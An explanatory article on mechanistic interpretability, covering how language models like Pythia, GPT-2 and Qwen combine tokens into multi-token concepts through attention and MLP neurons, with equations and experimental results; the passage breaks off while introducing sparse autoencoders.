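# How neurons encode concepts that span several tokens

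## Tokens, neurons and the problem of concepts that span several tokens

Language models such as GPT-4o and Llama 3 process text as tokens, which are chunks of text from a fixed list. A separate program, the tokenizer, splits whatever a person types into these tokens. A common English word is usually a single token, but names, set phrases and rarer words often take two or more. A multi-token concept is a word, name or phrase whose meaning belongs to several tokens together and to none of them alone. The model has to combine those tokens internally to represent the concept. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability, the attempt to reverse-engineer neural networks into steps a person can follow, study where in the model this happens and which neurons do it.

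### How text becomes tokens

Byte-pair encoding is a popular way to build a tokenizer. The algorithm, as described in *SuperBPE* (Liu, Hayase and colleagues, 2025), starts from single bytes, counts every pair of neighbouring tokens in a sample of text, merges the most frequent pair into a new token, and repeats until the vocabulary reaches a target size. The target is about 130,000 tokens for Llama 3, 200,000 for GPT-4o and 250,000 for Google's Gemma. Before merging, the algorithm splits the text at its spaces, and no merge may cross a split. Apart from runs of blank space, a space can appear only as the first character of a word. *Faster Superword Tokenization* (2026) also describes this restriction.

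"Social security" is always at least two tokens, however common the phrase is, because the tokenizer splits text at spaces. *Finding Neurons in a Haystack* (Gurnee, Nanda and colleagues, 2023) uses it as an example because the two words mean something very different together than they do apart. "Michael Jordan" also splits at the space, but many other people share each of his names. Researchers at Google DeepMind, who studied how a model recalls which sport an athlete plays, point out that sharing Jordan's first name doesn't make Michael Smith more likely to play basketball. The split in "Harvard" is more accidental, since it depends on whether a space comes before the word. In the tokenizer that Gurnee and colleagues used, "Harvard" is one token after a space but becomes "Har" and "vard" without one, so the model has to recognize the same university from two different inputs.

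The rule about spaces has exceptions. Chinese and Japanese are written without spaces, so a token in those languages can cover several words. The tokenizer that Liu and colleagues propose drops the rule partway through its training, which lets a frequent sequence of words become one "superword" token and encodes text in up to 33% fewer tokens. This changes which phrases are multi-token concepts but doesn't eliminate them, because no vocabulary of a few hundred thousand entries will hold every name.

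### One phrase through one layer

Suppose the input is just "social security", with "social" at position 1 and "security" at position 2. The model is a transformer, a stack of layers that all have the same design.

The model first looks up each token's vector, called its embedding, in a table. The table has one row per token, so "security" gets the same vector in "social security" as in "security guard" or "airport security". That vector may well contain some information about the phrase "social security", because "security" often follows "social" in ordinary text, but it cannot record whether "social" comes before it this time. Similarly, the embedding of "social" cannot record whether "security" comes next.

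The embedding is the starting value of the residual stream, a vector at each position that the layers read from and add their outputs to. At any depth, the stream is the sum of the embedding and the outputs of all earlier layers. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, describe it as a communication channel that does no processing itself. The stream has hundreds of dimensions in a small model and can have tens of thousands in a large one.

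Each layer has two parts. The attention part consists of several heads that operate in parallel, and it is the only part that moves information between positions. Leaving out some details of scaling, a head adds to the stream at position $i$ the vector

$$\sum_{j \le i} A_{ij}\, W_O W_V\, x_j$$

where $x_j$ is the stream at position $j$, $A_{ij}$ is the weight that position $i$ gives to position $j$, and the matrices $W_V$ and $W_O$, which the model learns in training, determine what the head copies and in what form. The sum runs only over the current position and earlier ones. Position 1 can therefore receive nothing from position 2, while position 2 can receive a copy of "social", typically through a previous-token head, a head that looks mainly one place back.

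A concept that spans several tokens can be complete only at its last token, because later tokens can't affect the computation at earlier positions. In "social security", the word after "social" could just as easily have been "media" or "worker". Both tokens are available at one position for the first time at "security".

The other part of the layer is the MLP (multi-layer perceptron), which works on each position by itself. Its hidden units are what the field means by neurons. A neuron computes one number, its activation:

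$$a = f(w \cdot x + b)$$

Here $x$ is the residual stream at the current position, after a rescaling step. The vector $w$ holds the neuron's input weights, one per dimension of the stream, so $w \cdot x$ is a weighted sum that is large when the stream points in the direction of $w$. The bias $b$ is a number that shifts the threshold, and $f$ is the activation function, which is fixed and non-linear. The simplest activation function, ReLU, turns negative values into zero and leaves positive values unchanged. Many language models use GELU, a smooth function with a similar shape. The neuron then adds $a \cdot v$ to the stream, where $a$ is its activation and $v$ is its output vector, which is also fixed once training ends. The MLP layer adds the sum of its neurons' contributions plus a constant. When a neuron's activation is well above zero, people say that the neuron fires. An MLP layer typically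 has four times as many neurons as the stream has dimensions.

After attention, the residual stream at the last token of a name is roughly the sum of a vector for the first name and a vector for the surname. A linear readout of this sum scores each token separately and adds the scores. The combined score for Michael Jordan and Tim Duncan must therefore equal the combined score for Michael Duncan and Tim Jordan, since the four tokens are the same. To treat the real basketball players differently from the swapped names, the model needs something that responds to the combination of tokens, which the nonlinearity of $f$ makes possible.

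Gurnee and colleagues worked on Pythia, a family of open models from the research group EleutherAI, in sizes from 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. In Pythia, the attention and MLP parts of a layer run in parallel instead of one after the other, so the MLP in the first layer receives information only about the current token. Its neurons therefore can't detect a two-token phrase, and the search for neurons that do has to begin in the second layer.

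### Detokenization

Detokenization is the process that turns a run of tokens into a representation of the word, name or phrase they form. The idea goes back to Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) at the AI company Anthropic. In *Softmax Linear Units*, they replaced the usual activation function with one in which large values suppress small ones, hoping to make neurons easier for people to understand. Judges spent a minute or two on each neuron without knowing which model it came from. In models with the new function and up to 40 layers, they found a plausible single explanation for about 60% of the neurons, compared with about 35% in ordinary models. The gain was much smaller in the largest model, which had 64 layers.

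Many early-layer neurons in these models fire at the end of a multi-token word or a compound. One fires on the "ing" of "Trending", which the tokenizer had split into "Trend" and "ing". Late-layer neurons often do the reverse. For example, one fires on "st" and raises the probability that "rag" comes next, as part of spelling out "stragglers". This suggests that early layers detokenize, middle layers handle more abstract ideas, and late layers turn those ideas back into tokens.

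This evidence was thin, and the team called the picture "very preliminary". They picked the examples informally and found them in models with an unusual activation function, after making almost no progress on early neurons in normal models. They also judged each neuron by the texts on which it fires hardest. That method can reveal a strong response to "Trending" but not weaker responses to other text, and in a note added later the team became more pessimistic about the method.

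The general idea has held up better than the first evidence for it. Kaplan, Oren and colleagues (2024), in *From Tokens to Words*, report that models combine the pieces of a word into a whole-word representation at its last token, mostly in the early and middle layers. Busigin and Pinter (2026), in *Inside the LLM Word Factory*, show what happens when models fail to combine the pieces. They split words that exist as single tokens and compared the results in Llama 2-7B, an open model from Meta. Given "advanced" as "ad" and "vanced", the model continued much as it does for the intact word, with words such as "technology". Given "advance" and "d", it predicted "raft", as though the "d" were the start of a new word. They ranked the splits across their pool of 8,933 words by how closely the model's late-layer vector matched the one for the intact word. The top fifth led to the same next-token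 prediction as the intact word 78% of the time, compared with 24% for the bottom fifth.

### Features, superposition and the tools of measurement

In this literature, a feature is a property of the input that the model represents. One example, from Neel Nanda's *A Comprehensive Mechanistic Interpretability Explainer & Glossary*, is that a token is the last one in the phrase "Eiffel Tower". Researchers usually assume that each feature has its own direction, a vector in the space of activations, and that the further the activations extend along it, the more strongly the feature is present. A model can then represent several features at once by adding their vectors.

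Directions at right angles do not interfere with each other, but a space of 768 dimensions has room for only 768 of them, and Nanda notes that the vocabulary alone may run to 50,000 tokens. In superposition, a model represents more features than it has dimensions or neurons by giving them overlapping directions. This causes interference, because when one feature is active, the ones that overlap with it look slightly active too. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, trained very small networks on artificial data and found that superposition appears when features are sparse, meaning that each is seldom active and two are seldom active at once. Token pairs seem a natural candidate, because many pairs are meaningful but any particular one is rare. A vocabulary of 50,000 allows 2.5 billion ordered pairs, most of them meaningless, while the largest Pythia model that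 Gurnee and colleagues studied has about 524,000 MLP neurons.

A polysemantic neuron fires on several unrelated things. If a layer represents more features than it has neurons, some of its neurons must be polysemantic. But polysemantic neurons can also occur when there are few features, because those features may not line up with single neurons. Gurnee and colleagues found a neuron in the 70-million-parameter Pythia model that responds to both "prime factors" and "International Coven", one of many such compound-word neurons.

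To find out whether a model represents a property, researchers often train a probe, a simple classifier that predicts the property from the model's internal activations. If the probe succeeds on new examples, the activations contain the information, but the model may not use it. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) takes the strict view that a feature is scientifically useful only when a causal test supports its interpretation.

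Ablation is the bluntest such test. Researchers replace a component's output with zero, its average, or its value on some other input, and see what gets worse. Gurnee and colleagues did this to single neurons that fire on French text. Zeroing one of them raised the model's prediction error on French by 8% on average in the smallest Pythia model, but by only 0.2% in the 6.9-billion-parameter model. A negligible effect from one neuron in a big model may therefore only mean that the neuron is one of very many. Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, also warn that the choice of replacement value can lead to different conclusions about the same model and task.

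Activation patching is more selective. The experimenter runs the model on one prompt and saves a component's activation, then runs the model on a second prompt and replaces the same component's activation with the saved one. If patching from "The Louvre is in" into "The Colosseum is in" moves the answer from Rome towards Paris, that component carries information about the landmark.

The result of activation patching can depend on which run the activations are copied from. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) shows this with an invented example based on the multi-token concept "Nobel Peace Prize". An attention head copies "Nobel" to the position of "Peace", and a neuron in the next layer uses the combination to predict "Prize". Replacing the head's output, the embeddings or the neuron's output in the intact run with activations from a run on random words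 breaks the prediction, so all three are necessary. Copying activations from the intact run into the run on random words restores "Prize" only at the neuron, because the head's signal isn't enough without "Peace". Using only this second test would lead to the wrong conclusion that the head plays no part.

### The question in dispute

Once both signals are present at the last token, joining them need not take much machinery. The Google DeepMind researchers write the simplest version as

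$$\mathrm{ReLU}(\text{is\_michael} + \text{is\_jordan} - 1)$$

where each term is 1 if that token is in place and 0 if it is not. The result is 1 for Michael Jordan and 0 for Michael Smith or Keith Jordan, and a single neuron can compute it. A model that spent a neuron on every name and phrase would soon run out of them, however. It may be that many polysemantic neurons in a layer each respond to the name among other things, and only their combined output picks it out. Or the work may not fit in one layer at all: the first few MLP layers could turn the two tokens into an intermediate code, which later layers then use to look up the sport. Is a multi-token concept encoded by one neuron, by a group of neurons in one layer, or by several layers in turn?

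## How the current and the previous token reach the same position

All three views start from the same input, the sum of two vectors at the last token of the concept. The first, the token-identity direction, is the vector for the current token. Attention adds the second, the previous-token direction, to record which token came just before. The views differ only on what neurons do with this sum.

### The sum at the last token

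Take the name "Tim Duncan" and follow the stream at "Duncan". It starts as the embedding of "Duncan", and the attention heads then add to it. The part that a head brings from "Tim" is the embedding of "Tim", multiplied by the head's value and output matrices and by the weight that the head gives to that position. Over all heads $h$ in the layer, this comes to

$$u(\text{previous}) = \sum_h A^h_{i,i-1}\, W_O^h W_V^h\, e(\text{previous})$$

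where $i$ is the position of "Duncan" and $e$ stands for a token's embedding. The whole stream at the last token is then

$$x = e(\text{current}) + u(\text{previous}) + r$$

The rest, $r$, is what the heads copy from earlier positions, plus some constants. The heads also copy something from "Duncan" to its own position. If the attention weights are fixed, this depends only on "Duncan", so we can count it as part of $e(\text{current})$.

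A neuron's weighted sum of the stream, with its bias written here as $b_0$, splits into the same parts:

$$s = w\cdot x + b_0 = \underbrace{w\cdot u(\text{previous})}_{a(\text{previous})} + \underbrace{w\cdot e(\text{current})}_{c(\text{current})} + \underbrace{w\cdot r + b_0}_{b}$$

The neuron's input score is $s = a(\text{previous}) + c(\text{current}) + b$, and its activation is $f(s)$. The function $a$ gives one number for each possible previous token, and $c$ gives one for each possible current token.

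This sum severely limits the scores a neuron can assign. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, 50,000 values of $a$, 50,000 values of $c$ and a single constant determine its scores on all 2.5 billion ordered pairs. $a(\text{Tim})$ is the same before "Duncan" as before any other surname, so a neuron can only raise its score for "Tim Duncan" by also raising its score for every other pair that starts with "Tim", every other pair that ends with "Duncan", or both. As long as the sum is exact, only the activation function or later layers can distinguish the pair from its parts.

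### How a head finds the previous position

A head computes the weights $A$ from attention scores. For each position $j$ that it can attend to, it computes a score from the stream at the current position and the stream at $j$, using two learned matrices, the query and key matrices. It then applies the softmax function, which exponentiates each score and divides by the sum of the exponentials, so that the weights add up to 1.

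Token embeddings carry no information about position, so it has to enter the scores another way. GPT-2 adds a learned vector for each position to the token embedding. Pythia and many other newer models instead use rotary embeddings, which rotate the vectors used to compute the score by an angle that depends on position. This makes the score depend on the distance between the two tokens.

In GPT-2 it is possible to see from the weights alone how position and token identity enter the first layer's scores. Kamoda, Heinzerling and colleagues (2025), in *Weight-based Analysis of Detokenization in Language Models*, did this for the smallest version, which has 124 million parameters and 12 layers. At the start of the first layer, the stream at position $i$ is a token embedding $e_i$ plus a position vector $p_i$, and normalization divides this by a number $\sigma_i$. Multiplying out the score gives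 six terms:

$$z_{ij} = \frac{e_i^\top W e_j + p_i^\top W p_j + p_i^\top W e_j + e_i^\top W p_j}{\sigma_i\,\sigma_j} + \frac{\beta^\top e_j + \beta^\top p_j}{\sigma_j}$$

$W$ is the product of the head's query and key matrices, and $\beta$ is a vector that comes from the query bias. The term $e_i^\top W e_j$ compares the two tokens, and $p_i^\top W p_j$ compares the two positions. The last two terms depend only on the position the head might attend to.

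Two of the terms involve position alone. The term $\beta^\top p_j$ rises almost steadily with $j$, so later positions score higher. The term $p_i^\top W p_j$ oscillates, but it is also high for positions near the current one. After the softmax, the oscillations nearly vanish and the nearest tokens get most of the weight. Kamoda and colleagues checked this against real text at position 500. Head 7 behaved much as the position terms predict. Head 1 attended mostly to its own position, because its token comparison strongly favours identical tokens and outweighs the position terms.

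A preference for late positions alone would favor the current position over the previous one. Several heads in layers 2 and 3 of the same model also give a lower score to any position whose token matches the current one. This lowers the score of the current position, and because the model blocks attention to future positions, the previous position has the highest remaining score. The method works less well when the same token occurs twice in a row, because the previous position then gets the lower score too.

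Gibson (2025), in *Decomposing Attention To Find Context-Sensitive Neurons*, splits the first layer of the same model in a slightly different way. He approximates each head's attention from position $n$ to position $j$ as a product of two factors, rescaled to sum to 1:

$$A_{nj} \approx \frac{\text{pos}_{nj}\cdot \text{content}_{j}}{\sum_k \text{pos}_{nk}\cdot \text{content}_{k}}$$

The positional factor is how the head would spread its attention if every token were the same. The content factor depends on the token at position $j$ and, to some extent, on the current token. Gibson finds three shapes for the positional factor: in some heads attention concentrates on nearby positions, in some it fades slowly with distance, and in some it is almost even. The shape moves along with the current position and depends only weakly on which token is there. A head whose attention is mostly positional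 therefore copies the previous token in nearly the same proportion whatever the current token is, as the sum requires. Gibson tested the approximation on six heads whose attention fades slowly, and it typically misplaced about 5% of the attention. Head 7 was not among the six, so this result is weak evidence about the head that does most to join tokens.

In a more recent model, the mechanism for attending to recent tokens is less tidy than the single head with a single job that the phrase "previous-token head" suggests. Braun, Clive-Griffin and Sharkey (2026), in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, split the weight matrices of a four-layer model with 67 million parameters and rotary embeddings into simple pieces, and trained the split so that as few pieces as possible are needed for each input. In one attention layer, a single piece of the query matrix and a single piece of the key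 matrix account for most of the attention to recent tokens. Both are in use at nearly every token (96.7% and 99.8%, respectively), and their interaction is strongest at short distances. When Braun and colleagues removed pieces of the query matrix one at a time, only removing this one greatly reduced attention to recent positions.

The same two pieces act in several heads at once. Even the head that attends most to the previous token gives it only about 60% of its attention on average. In most models, the vector $u(\text{previous})$ is therefore probably a sum of partial copies from several heads, each of which also copies other things.

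### Keeping the two tokens distinct

A sum does not depend on the order of its terms. If the heads copied the previous token's embedding unchanged and with full weight, "James Duncan" and "Duncan James" would produce the same vector, and no later layer could distinguish the two names using that vector alone.

The value and output matrices let a neuron distinguish the current token from the same token in the previous position. When "Duncan" is the surname, it contributes $e(\text{Duncan})$ to the stream at the last token. When it is the first name, it contributes roughly $W_O W_V\, e(\text{Duncan})$, which can point in a very different direction. A neuron's weights can then give a large value for $c(\text{Duncan})$ and a value near zero for $a(\text{Duncan})$, so that the neuron responds to "Duncan" only as a surname.

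The stream has room for both directions. Elhage and colleagues found that token embeddings mostly occupy a fairly small fraction of its dimensions, at least in large models. Each head works in a space of only 64 or 128 dimensions, so heads can write to parts of the stream that the embeddings and other heads don't use. The query and key matrices determine which position a head copies from, but the head applies the same map $W_O W_V$ to every token it copies. For a fixed attention weight, a given previous token therefore always adds the same vector, so a table with one row per token could replace the head.

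GPT-2 Small's stream has 768 dimensions and each layer has 12 heads, so each head can only pass on a 64-dimensional projection of the previous token's embedding. Any one head will therefore lose some differences between tokens. Several heads that read from different parts of the embedding can carry more, which may be why previous-token behaviour is spread across heads. In the model that Braun and colleagues studied, the heads that take part seem to read from largely separate parts of the stream and write to mostly different parts. But the effects are small compared with what random matrices would give, and Braun and colleagues describe the evidence as weak.

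### A second embedding in Pythia

In GPT-2, the MLP in each layer runs after the attention, so even the first MLP receives information from both tokens. In Pythia, where the two run in parallel, the output of the first MLP (called MLP 0 because layers are counted from zero) depends only on the current token, so it is in effect a second embedding table. The Google DeepMind team points out that one could compute MLP 0's output once for each token in the vocabulary and replace the MLP with a table of the results without changing the model's output.

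This changes what the sum contains. Write $E_t$ for token $t$'s row in the ordinary table and $M_t$ for its row in the table that stands in for MLP 0. By the start of layer 2, the current token has contributed both rows at its own position. The previous token has contributed through the heads of layer 0, which can copy only $E_t$, and through the heads of layer 1, which can copy $M_t$ as well. If the attention weights are fixed, the two contributions are

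$$e(t) = E_t + M_t, \qquad u(t) = L_0\, E_t + L_1\,(E_t + M_t)$$

where $L_0$ is the sum of the value-output maps of the heads in layer 0, each multiplied by its average attention from the last token to the one before it, and $L_1$ is the same for layer 1. Both $e$ and $u$ are then tables with one vector per token. The formulas leave out MLP 1, which receives both tokens and so could already have begun to combine them. They also assume that the heads attend in the same way to every name. Both assumptions need testing on a real task.

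### From a language model to two lookup tables

In *Fact Finding*, a series of posts from December 2023, Nanda, Rajamanoharan and colleagues from the same Google DeepMind team tested them on the task of recalling which sport an athlete plays. They used Pythia 2.8B, the smallest model they found that could do the task well for a large number of athletes. Each prompt gave one example about the golfer Tiger Woods, then a sentence for the model to complete, such as "Fact: Michael Jordan plays the sport of". The example improved the model's answers, and golf was a neutral choice because every athlete in the test played baseball, basketball or American football.

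The team began with several thousand athletes from Wikidata and kept 1,500 for whom the model put more than half of its probability on the correct sport, so the full model's accuracy is 100% by construction. Some lucky guesses may also have passed the filter. If the model guessed a sport for each of a thousand athletes it knew nothing about, about a third of the guesses would be right, though the 50% threshold should exclude many of those.

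The team wanted to replace as much of the model as possible with something simpler and see how much accuracy remained. They first replaced the output of each head and MLP at the prompt's final token with its output for an athlete from another sport, and measured only the direct effect on the model's answer. Few components had much effect. The most important heads attended mainly to the last token of the athlete's name, so information about the sport had to be present at that token already.

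One head in layer 16 stood out, partly because other important heads relied on its output. The team multiplied the head's value-output map by the vectors that the model uses to score the words "baseball", "basketball" and "football". This produced a linear probe built entirely from the model's weights, so it needed no training data. They applied the probe to the stream at the last name token in place of everything the model does from layer 16 onwards, and it still picked the right sport for 98% of the athletes. At least some of the errors arose because the probe was always applied to the last name token, while for some athletes the head attends to an earlier one. The model may have already identified those athletes by the earlier token.

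The team then made two changes to what the model does before layer 16. First, they removed the example and the rest of the sentence, leaving only the athlete's name after a start-of-text marker, and the sport was still readable with little loss. Then they replaced the output of every attention layer from layer 2 onwards with its average. This also did little damage, whereas removing the attention in layer 0 or layer 1 did severe damage. Attention has evidently combined the parts of the name by the end of layer 1. After that, only a stack of MLPs remains, all working at the last token of the name.

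The team made the final changes to layers 0 and 1 themselves. They replaced the output of MLP 1 with its average, so that only attention could bring the two tokens together in these layers. The table gives the accuracy when the probe reads the stream after layer 6 and after layer 15, with each change added to the ones above it.

| What the model does without | After layer 6 | After layer 15 |
|---|---|---|
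| Layers 16 and up (the probe takes their place) | about 90% | 98% |
| Also the rest of the prompt, and attention from layer 2 on | 85% | 94% |
| Also MLP 1 | 81% | 90% |

Removing the context and the later attention lowers accuracy by about four or five percentage points at either depth, and removing MLP 1 lowers it by another four. MLP 1 therefore contributes something, and the sum that enters layer 2 is only part of what the intact model has at that point, but most of the accuracy remains without MLP 1.

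For names of exactly two tokens, the team also froze the attention patterns, so that each head gave the first name the same weight for every athlete. They saw little additional loss. The input to layer 2 is then exactly the sum of a vector from a table of first names, a vector from a table of surnames, and a constant from the start-of-text marker. The two tables have separate ranges, which keeps "Duncan" the first name distinct from "Duncan" the surname. The Google DeepMind team reports in the next post in the series that MLPs 2 to 6 could still identify the sport from this sum with 86% accuracy. This figure comes from a filtered set of two-token names, so it isn't comparable with the 81% in the table.

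This is good evidence that, in this task, attention mostly moves tokens and the MLPs combine them. The sport is hard to read from the sum itself with a linear probe, but easy to read after a few MLP layers. The accuracy figures are a less reliable measure of how much combining takes place, because there were only three sports to choose from and a surname's embedding often carries some hint of the sport by itself. An 86% score therefore doesn't mean that the model combined the two tokens correctly for 86% of the athletes.

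### Where the sum is only approximate

Freezing the attention patterns also stopped them from depending on how well two tokens go together, which might matter for other concepts. Kamoda and colleagues found this dependence in some heads in GPT-2's first layer. For a given current token, they ranked all 50,257 tokens in the vocabulary by the term $e_i^\top W e_j$. For "iens", head 7 gives the highest values to " sap" and "Al", which complete "sapiens" and "Aliens". For " Jackson", the top three are " Peter", " Jesse" and " Michael".

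They then compared these values with the frequency of each pair of tokens in a large collection of web text. Their measure is 1 if the head always gives frequent pairs higher values and 0.5 if there is no relation. Head 7 averaged 0.88 over all current tokens, and head 1, which favours identical tokens, averaged 0.40. So if two tokens often occur together, head 7 tends to give more weight to the first of them when it reaches the second. What it copies is

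$$A(\text{previous}, \text{current})\; W_O W_V\, e(\text{previous})$$

The previous token still determines the vector's direction, but the vector's length now depends on the pair. The contribution $a(\text{previous})$ is therefore no longer a fixed number for each token: " Peter" can contribute more before " Jackson" than before an unlikely surname. Part of recognizing the pair then happens in attention, before any neuron is involved. A head that only favoured certain previous tokens, whatever the current token is, would leave the sum more or less intact. Head 7 also has a preference of this kind, for rare tokens over common ones.

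The athlete experiment is the only direct test of how much this matters, and it found little effect. That result covers one task in one model, and Kamoda and colleagues didn't measure how freezing attention changes GPT-2's predictions. Their analysis also covers only the first layer and doesn't explain how a head avoids joining neighbouring tokens when the current one is already a whole word. Freezing attention is a common simplification in other work. In a post on the Transformer Circuits Thread, Anthropic researchers note that their diagrams of how features affect one another treat attention patterns as constant and leave out why the heads attend where they do. Methods like these can't detect any information about token pairs that the attention pattern carries.

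Normalization is another source of error. Before the stream enters an MLP, the model divides it by a number $\sigma(x)$ that is proportional to the length of the vector (after subtracting the mean), so the neuron's score is really

$$s = \frac{w\cdot e(\text{current}) + w\cdot u(\text{previous}) + w\cdot r}{\sigma(x)} + b_0$$

The divisor depends on both tokens. Leaving out $r$, the squared length of the stream is $|e|^2 + |u|^2 + 2\,e\cdot u$. The last term is close to zero if the two directions are nearly at right angles, but even then the square root keeps the score from splitting exactly into one part per token. The effect is probably small in practice. Gibson finds that in GPT-2 Small the divisor before the first MLP varies little once the position and the current token are fixed, so the previous token influences it only slightly. Dividing by a positive number also can't change the sign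 of the sum it divides. Normalization could therefore push a neuron past its threshold in a borderline case, but it is a poor substitute for the neuron's own activation function.

The constant $b$ isn't really constant either, because $r$ includes whatever the heads copy from the surrounding text. Gibson's six heads with slowly fading attention supply a kind of running summary of that text, and he found more than a hundred neurons in the first MLP that are sensitive to it. Words such as "favour", "centre" and "BBC" raise the score of one of these neurons, and "favor", "center" and "Texas" lower it. If such a neuron also responded to a particular pair of tokens, it might fire on the pair in a British newspaper but not in an American one. The Google DeepMind team avoided this by removing everything before the name.

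Longer concepts are the least understood case. For a three-token name, the natural extension of the sum is

$$x = e(t_3) + u_1(t_2) + u_2(t_1) + r$$

with a separate table for each distance from the last token. This requires heads that treat the two earlier positions differently. A head that gave equal weight to both would apply the same map to each and lose their order. The Google DeepMind team suspected that a sum of this kind would work for athletes with longer names, but they did not pursue it. There is also a reason to doubt that it would be enough. The first two tokens already meet at the second token's position, so the MLPs there can combine them before attention copies the result to the third, and patching experiments on longer words in Llama 2 point to relays of this sort. The last token would then receive something that the model has already built from the first two, which no table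 with one row per token could supply.

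## The view that one neuron detects the concept

The simplest of the three views is that a single neuron detects the concept. Once the vectors for "social" and "security" are both present at the last token, a neuron that responds only to the two together could turn them into a representation of the phrase in one step.

### A neuron as an AND gate

The formula given earlier for Michael Jordan works for "social security" as well. "Social" as the previous token and "security" as the current one each add 1 to the neuron's score, every other token adds 0, and the bias is −1:

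$$\mathrm{ReLU}(\text{is\_social} + \text{is\_security} - 1)$$

| Previous token | Current token | Example | Score | Activation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| other | other | "green tea" | −1 | 0 |
| "social" | other | "social worker" | 0 | 0 |
| other | "security" | "airport security" | 0 | 0 |
| "social" | "security" | "social security" | 1 | 1 |

The neuron computes a logical AND, because it fires only if both tokens are in place. Its output vector can point in a direction that stands for the phrase, and later layers can read that direction. With GELU, which Pythia uses, the same weights give about −0.16 for the first row, 0 for the next two and 0.84 for the last.

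Real tokens would not all add exactly 0, but the neuron can still detect "social security" as long as "social" adds more than any other previous token and "security" adds more than any other current token. Every other pair then scores lower than "social security", so some value of the bias puts the threshold between its score and the next highest. In a stream with hundreds of dimensions, weights that single out these two tokens should be easy to find.

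The Google DeepMind team proposed the non-linear excess as a measure of how closely a neuron approximates an AND. It is the average activation when both tokens are present, minus the average when only the first is, minus the average when only the second is, plus the average when neither is. A perfect AND gives 1, a neuron that only adds its inputs gives 0, and a logical OR gives −1. The GELU neuron above gives about 0.68.

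### MLP layers as lookup tables

Geva, Schuster and colleagues (2020), in *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Are Key-Value Memories*, gave a more general account of MLP layers that fits the AND gate well. Leaving out biases, they write the sum of the neurons' contributions as

$$\mathrm{MLP}(x) = \sum_i f(x \cdot k_i)\, v_i$$

where $k_i$ is the input weight vector of neuron $i$ and $v_i$ is its output vector. This is almost the same formula as that of a key-value memory, a kind of lookup table in which each entry has a key to match against the input and a value to return. The usual neural memory applies a softmax to the matches so that they sum to 1, and the MLP layer does not. On this reading, a "social security" neuron is an entry whose key is the phrase and whose value is something the model has learned about it.

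To see what real keys match, Geva and colleagues sampled ten neurons from each layer of a 16-layer model trained on Wikipedia text, with 4,096 neurons per layer. For each neuron, an expert read the 25 pieces of training text on which it activated most strongly and looked for patterns that occurred at least three times. The experts found at least one pattern for all 160 neurons. In the first nine layers, the patterns were mostly shallow, and often the texts ended in the same word. One first-layer neuron, for example, responded to text ending in "substitutes". In the later layers, the patterns had more to do with meaning, such as texts being about TV shows.

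These results support the idea that neurons detect patterns, but they give less support to the idea that each neuron detects only one. The experts found an average of 3.6 patterns per neuron, even though they looked only at the strongest activations. A typical input also activated between 10% and 50% of the neurons in a layer. Geva and colleagues converted each value vector into a ranking of possible next tokens. For at least 68% of inputs, the layer's combined output ranked a different token first than any single neuron did.

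The values of early neurons are also hard to interpret. In the first ten layers, a value's top-ranked token almost never matched the next token in the text that activated the neuron most strongly. In later layers the agreement rate rose to 3.5%, which is low but far above the 0.0004% expected by chance. Early neurons, which would do the detokenizing, evidently don't store predictions of the next word in a form that this method can detect. They may instead write a representation of the phrase for later layers to use, but the experiment can't show whether they do.

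### Neurons for particular phrases and names

The neuron that Anthropic found in 2022, which fires on the "ing" of "Trending", looks like an entry in such a table. *Neurons in Large Language Models* (2023) describes a more systematic search of Meta's OPT models, which use ReLU, so their inactive neurons output exactly zero. Some neurons in the early layers fire only on particular tokens or sequences of two or three tokens. Each layer mostly covers sequences that earlier layers don't. Larger models have more of these neurons, and the difference is greater for longer sequences, so models with more neurons to spare seem to use some of them for specific sequences.

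A neuron that fires only on one sequence doesn't necessarily combine the tokens. If "vard" hardly ever occurs except after "Har", a neuron that responds only to "vard" will look like a "Harvard" neuron.

In *Friends and Grandmothers in Silico*, Yona, Barzilay and colleagues (2026) make the strongest recent case for one neuron per name. The title alludes to the "grandmother cell", a hypothetical brain cell that responds only to one's grandmother. The researchers wrote prompts such as "The origin of Donald Trump" and "The role of Donald Trump" for 200 popular people, places and other subjects. For each subject, they looked for the neuron whose activation at the last token of the name differed most strongly and consistently from its usual level. In Qwen2.5-7B, an open model from Alibaba, this neuron was in the first six of 28 layers for 99% of the subjects.

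Yona and colleagues then multiplied the activation of the Barack Obama neuron by −3. The model's score for recalling facts about Obama fell from 1.0 to 0.12, while its score for Donald Trump stayed at 0.996. Of the 200 neurons, 131 passed a test of this kind. Multiplying by −3 is a harsher intervention than ablation because it pushes the model away from the subject instead of just removing the neuron's contribution. The results therefore don't show that ablating the neuron would stop the model from recalling facts about Obama.

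In the opposite test, they replaced the name in a question with "X", gave X an average representation of all the subjects, and switched on one subject's neuron. They used 109 questions that the model got right when the name was present, and counted an answer as right if its first token was among the model's top five predictions. The model got 63.3% right with the correct neuron switched on, and 1.8% with only the average representation or with another subject's neuron switched on. The 63.3% is probably somewhat optimistic, because they chose the best of nine strengths for each subject.

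These tests show that one neuron's output can be enough to bring up a subject, but they give less evidence about what makes the neuron fire. "Japan" and "Empire of Japan" share a neuron, as do "Troy" and "Helen of Troy", and "Madrid" and "Atlético de Madrid". The names in each pair end in the same word, so the neuron may respond to that word whatever comes before it. A neuron that responded to "Obama" alone would also have passed the Obama tests. Yona and colleagues did not try swapped pairs, which would have shown whether the first name matters.

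Their results for other forms of the same name are harder to explain by the last token alone. One neuron ranked highest for both "FBI" and the agency's full name, and another ranked highest for "Paris" written in several scripts. This suggests that these neurons respond to the subject itself. But the FBI neuron is in layer 2, so the two MLP layers before it may have combined the tokens, and the neuron could represent the concept without having combined them itself.

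The findings also transfer poorly to other model families. In Llama 3.1 8B, 40 of the 200 neurons passed the suppression test, and only five of those also passed the placeholder test. The numbers were the same in Mistral 7B. The results were better in OLMo 7B, where 23 of the 37 neurons that passed the suppression test also passed the placeholder test, but suppressing its Obama neuron also affected the model's recall about Trump.

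### Are neurons a worse unit than learned features?

Many researchers gave up on single neurons because of superposition. If a model spreads its features over many neurons, a better unit of analysis may be the output of a sparse autoencoder (SAE), a separate network that researchers train on the model's activations. An SAE rebuilds an activation vector $x$ as

$$\hat{x} = \mathrm{ReLU}(x W_{\text{enc}} + b_{\text{enc}})\, W_{\text{dec}} + b_{\text{dec}}$$

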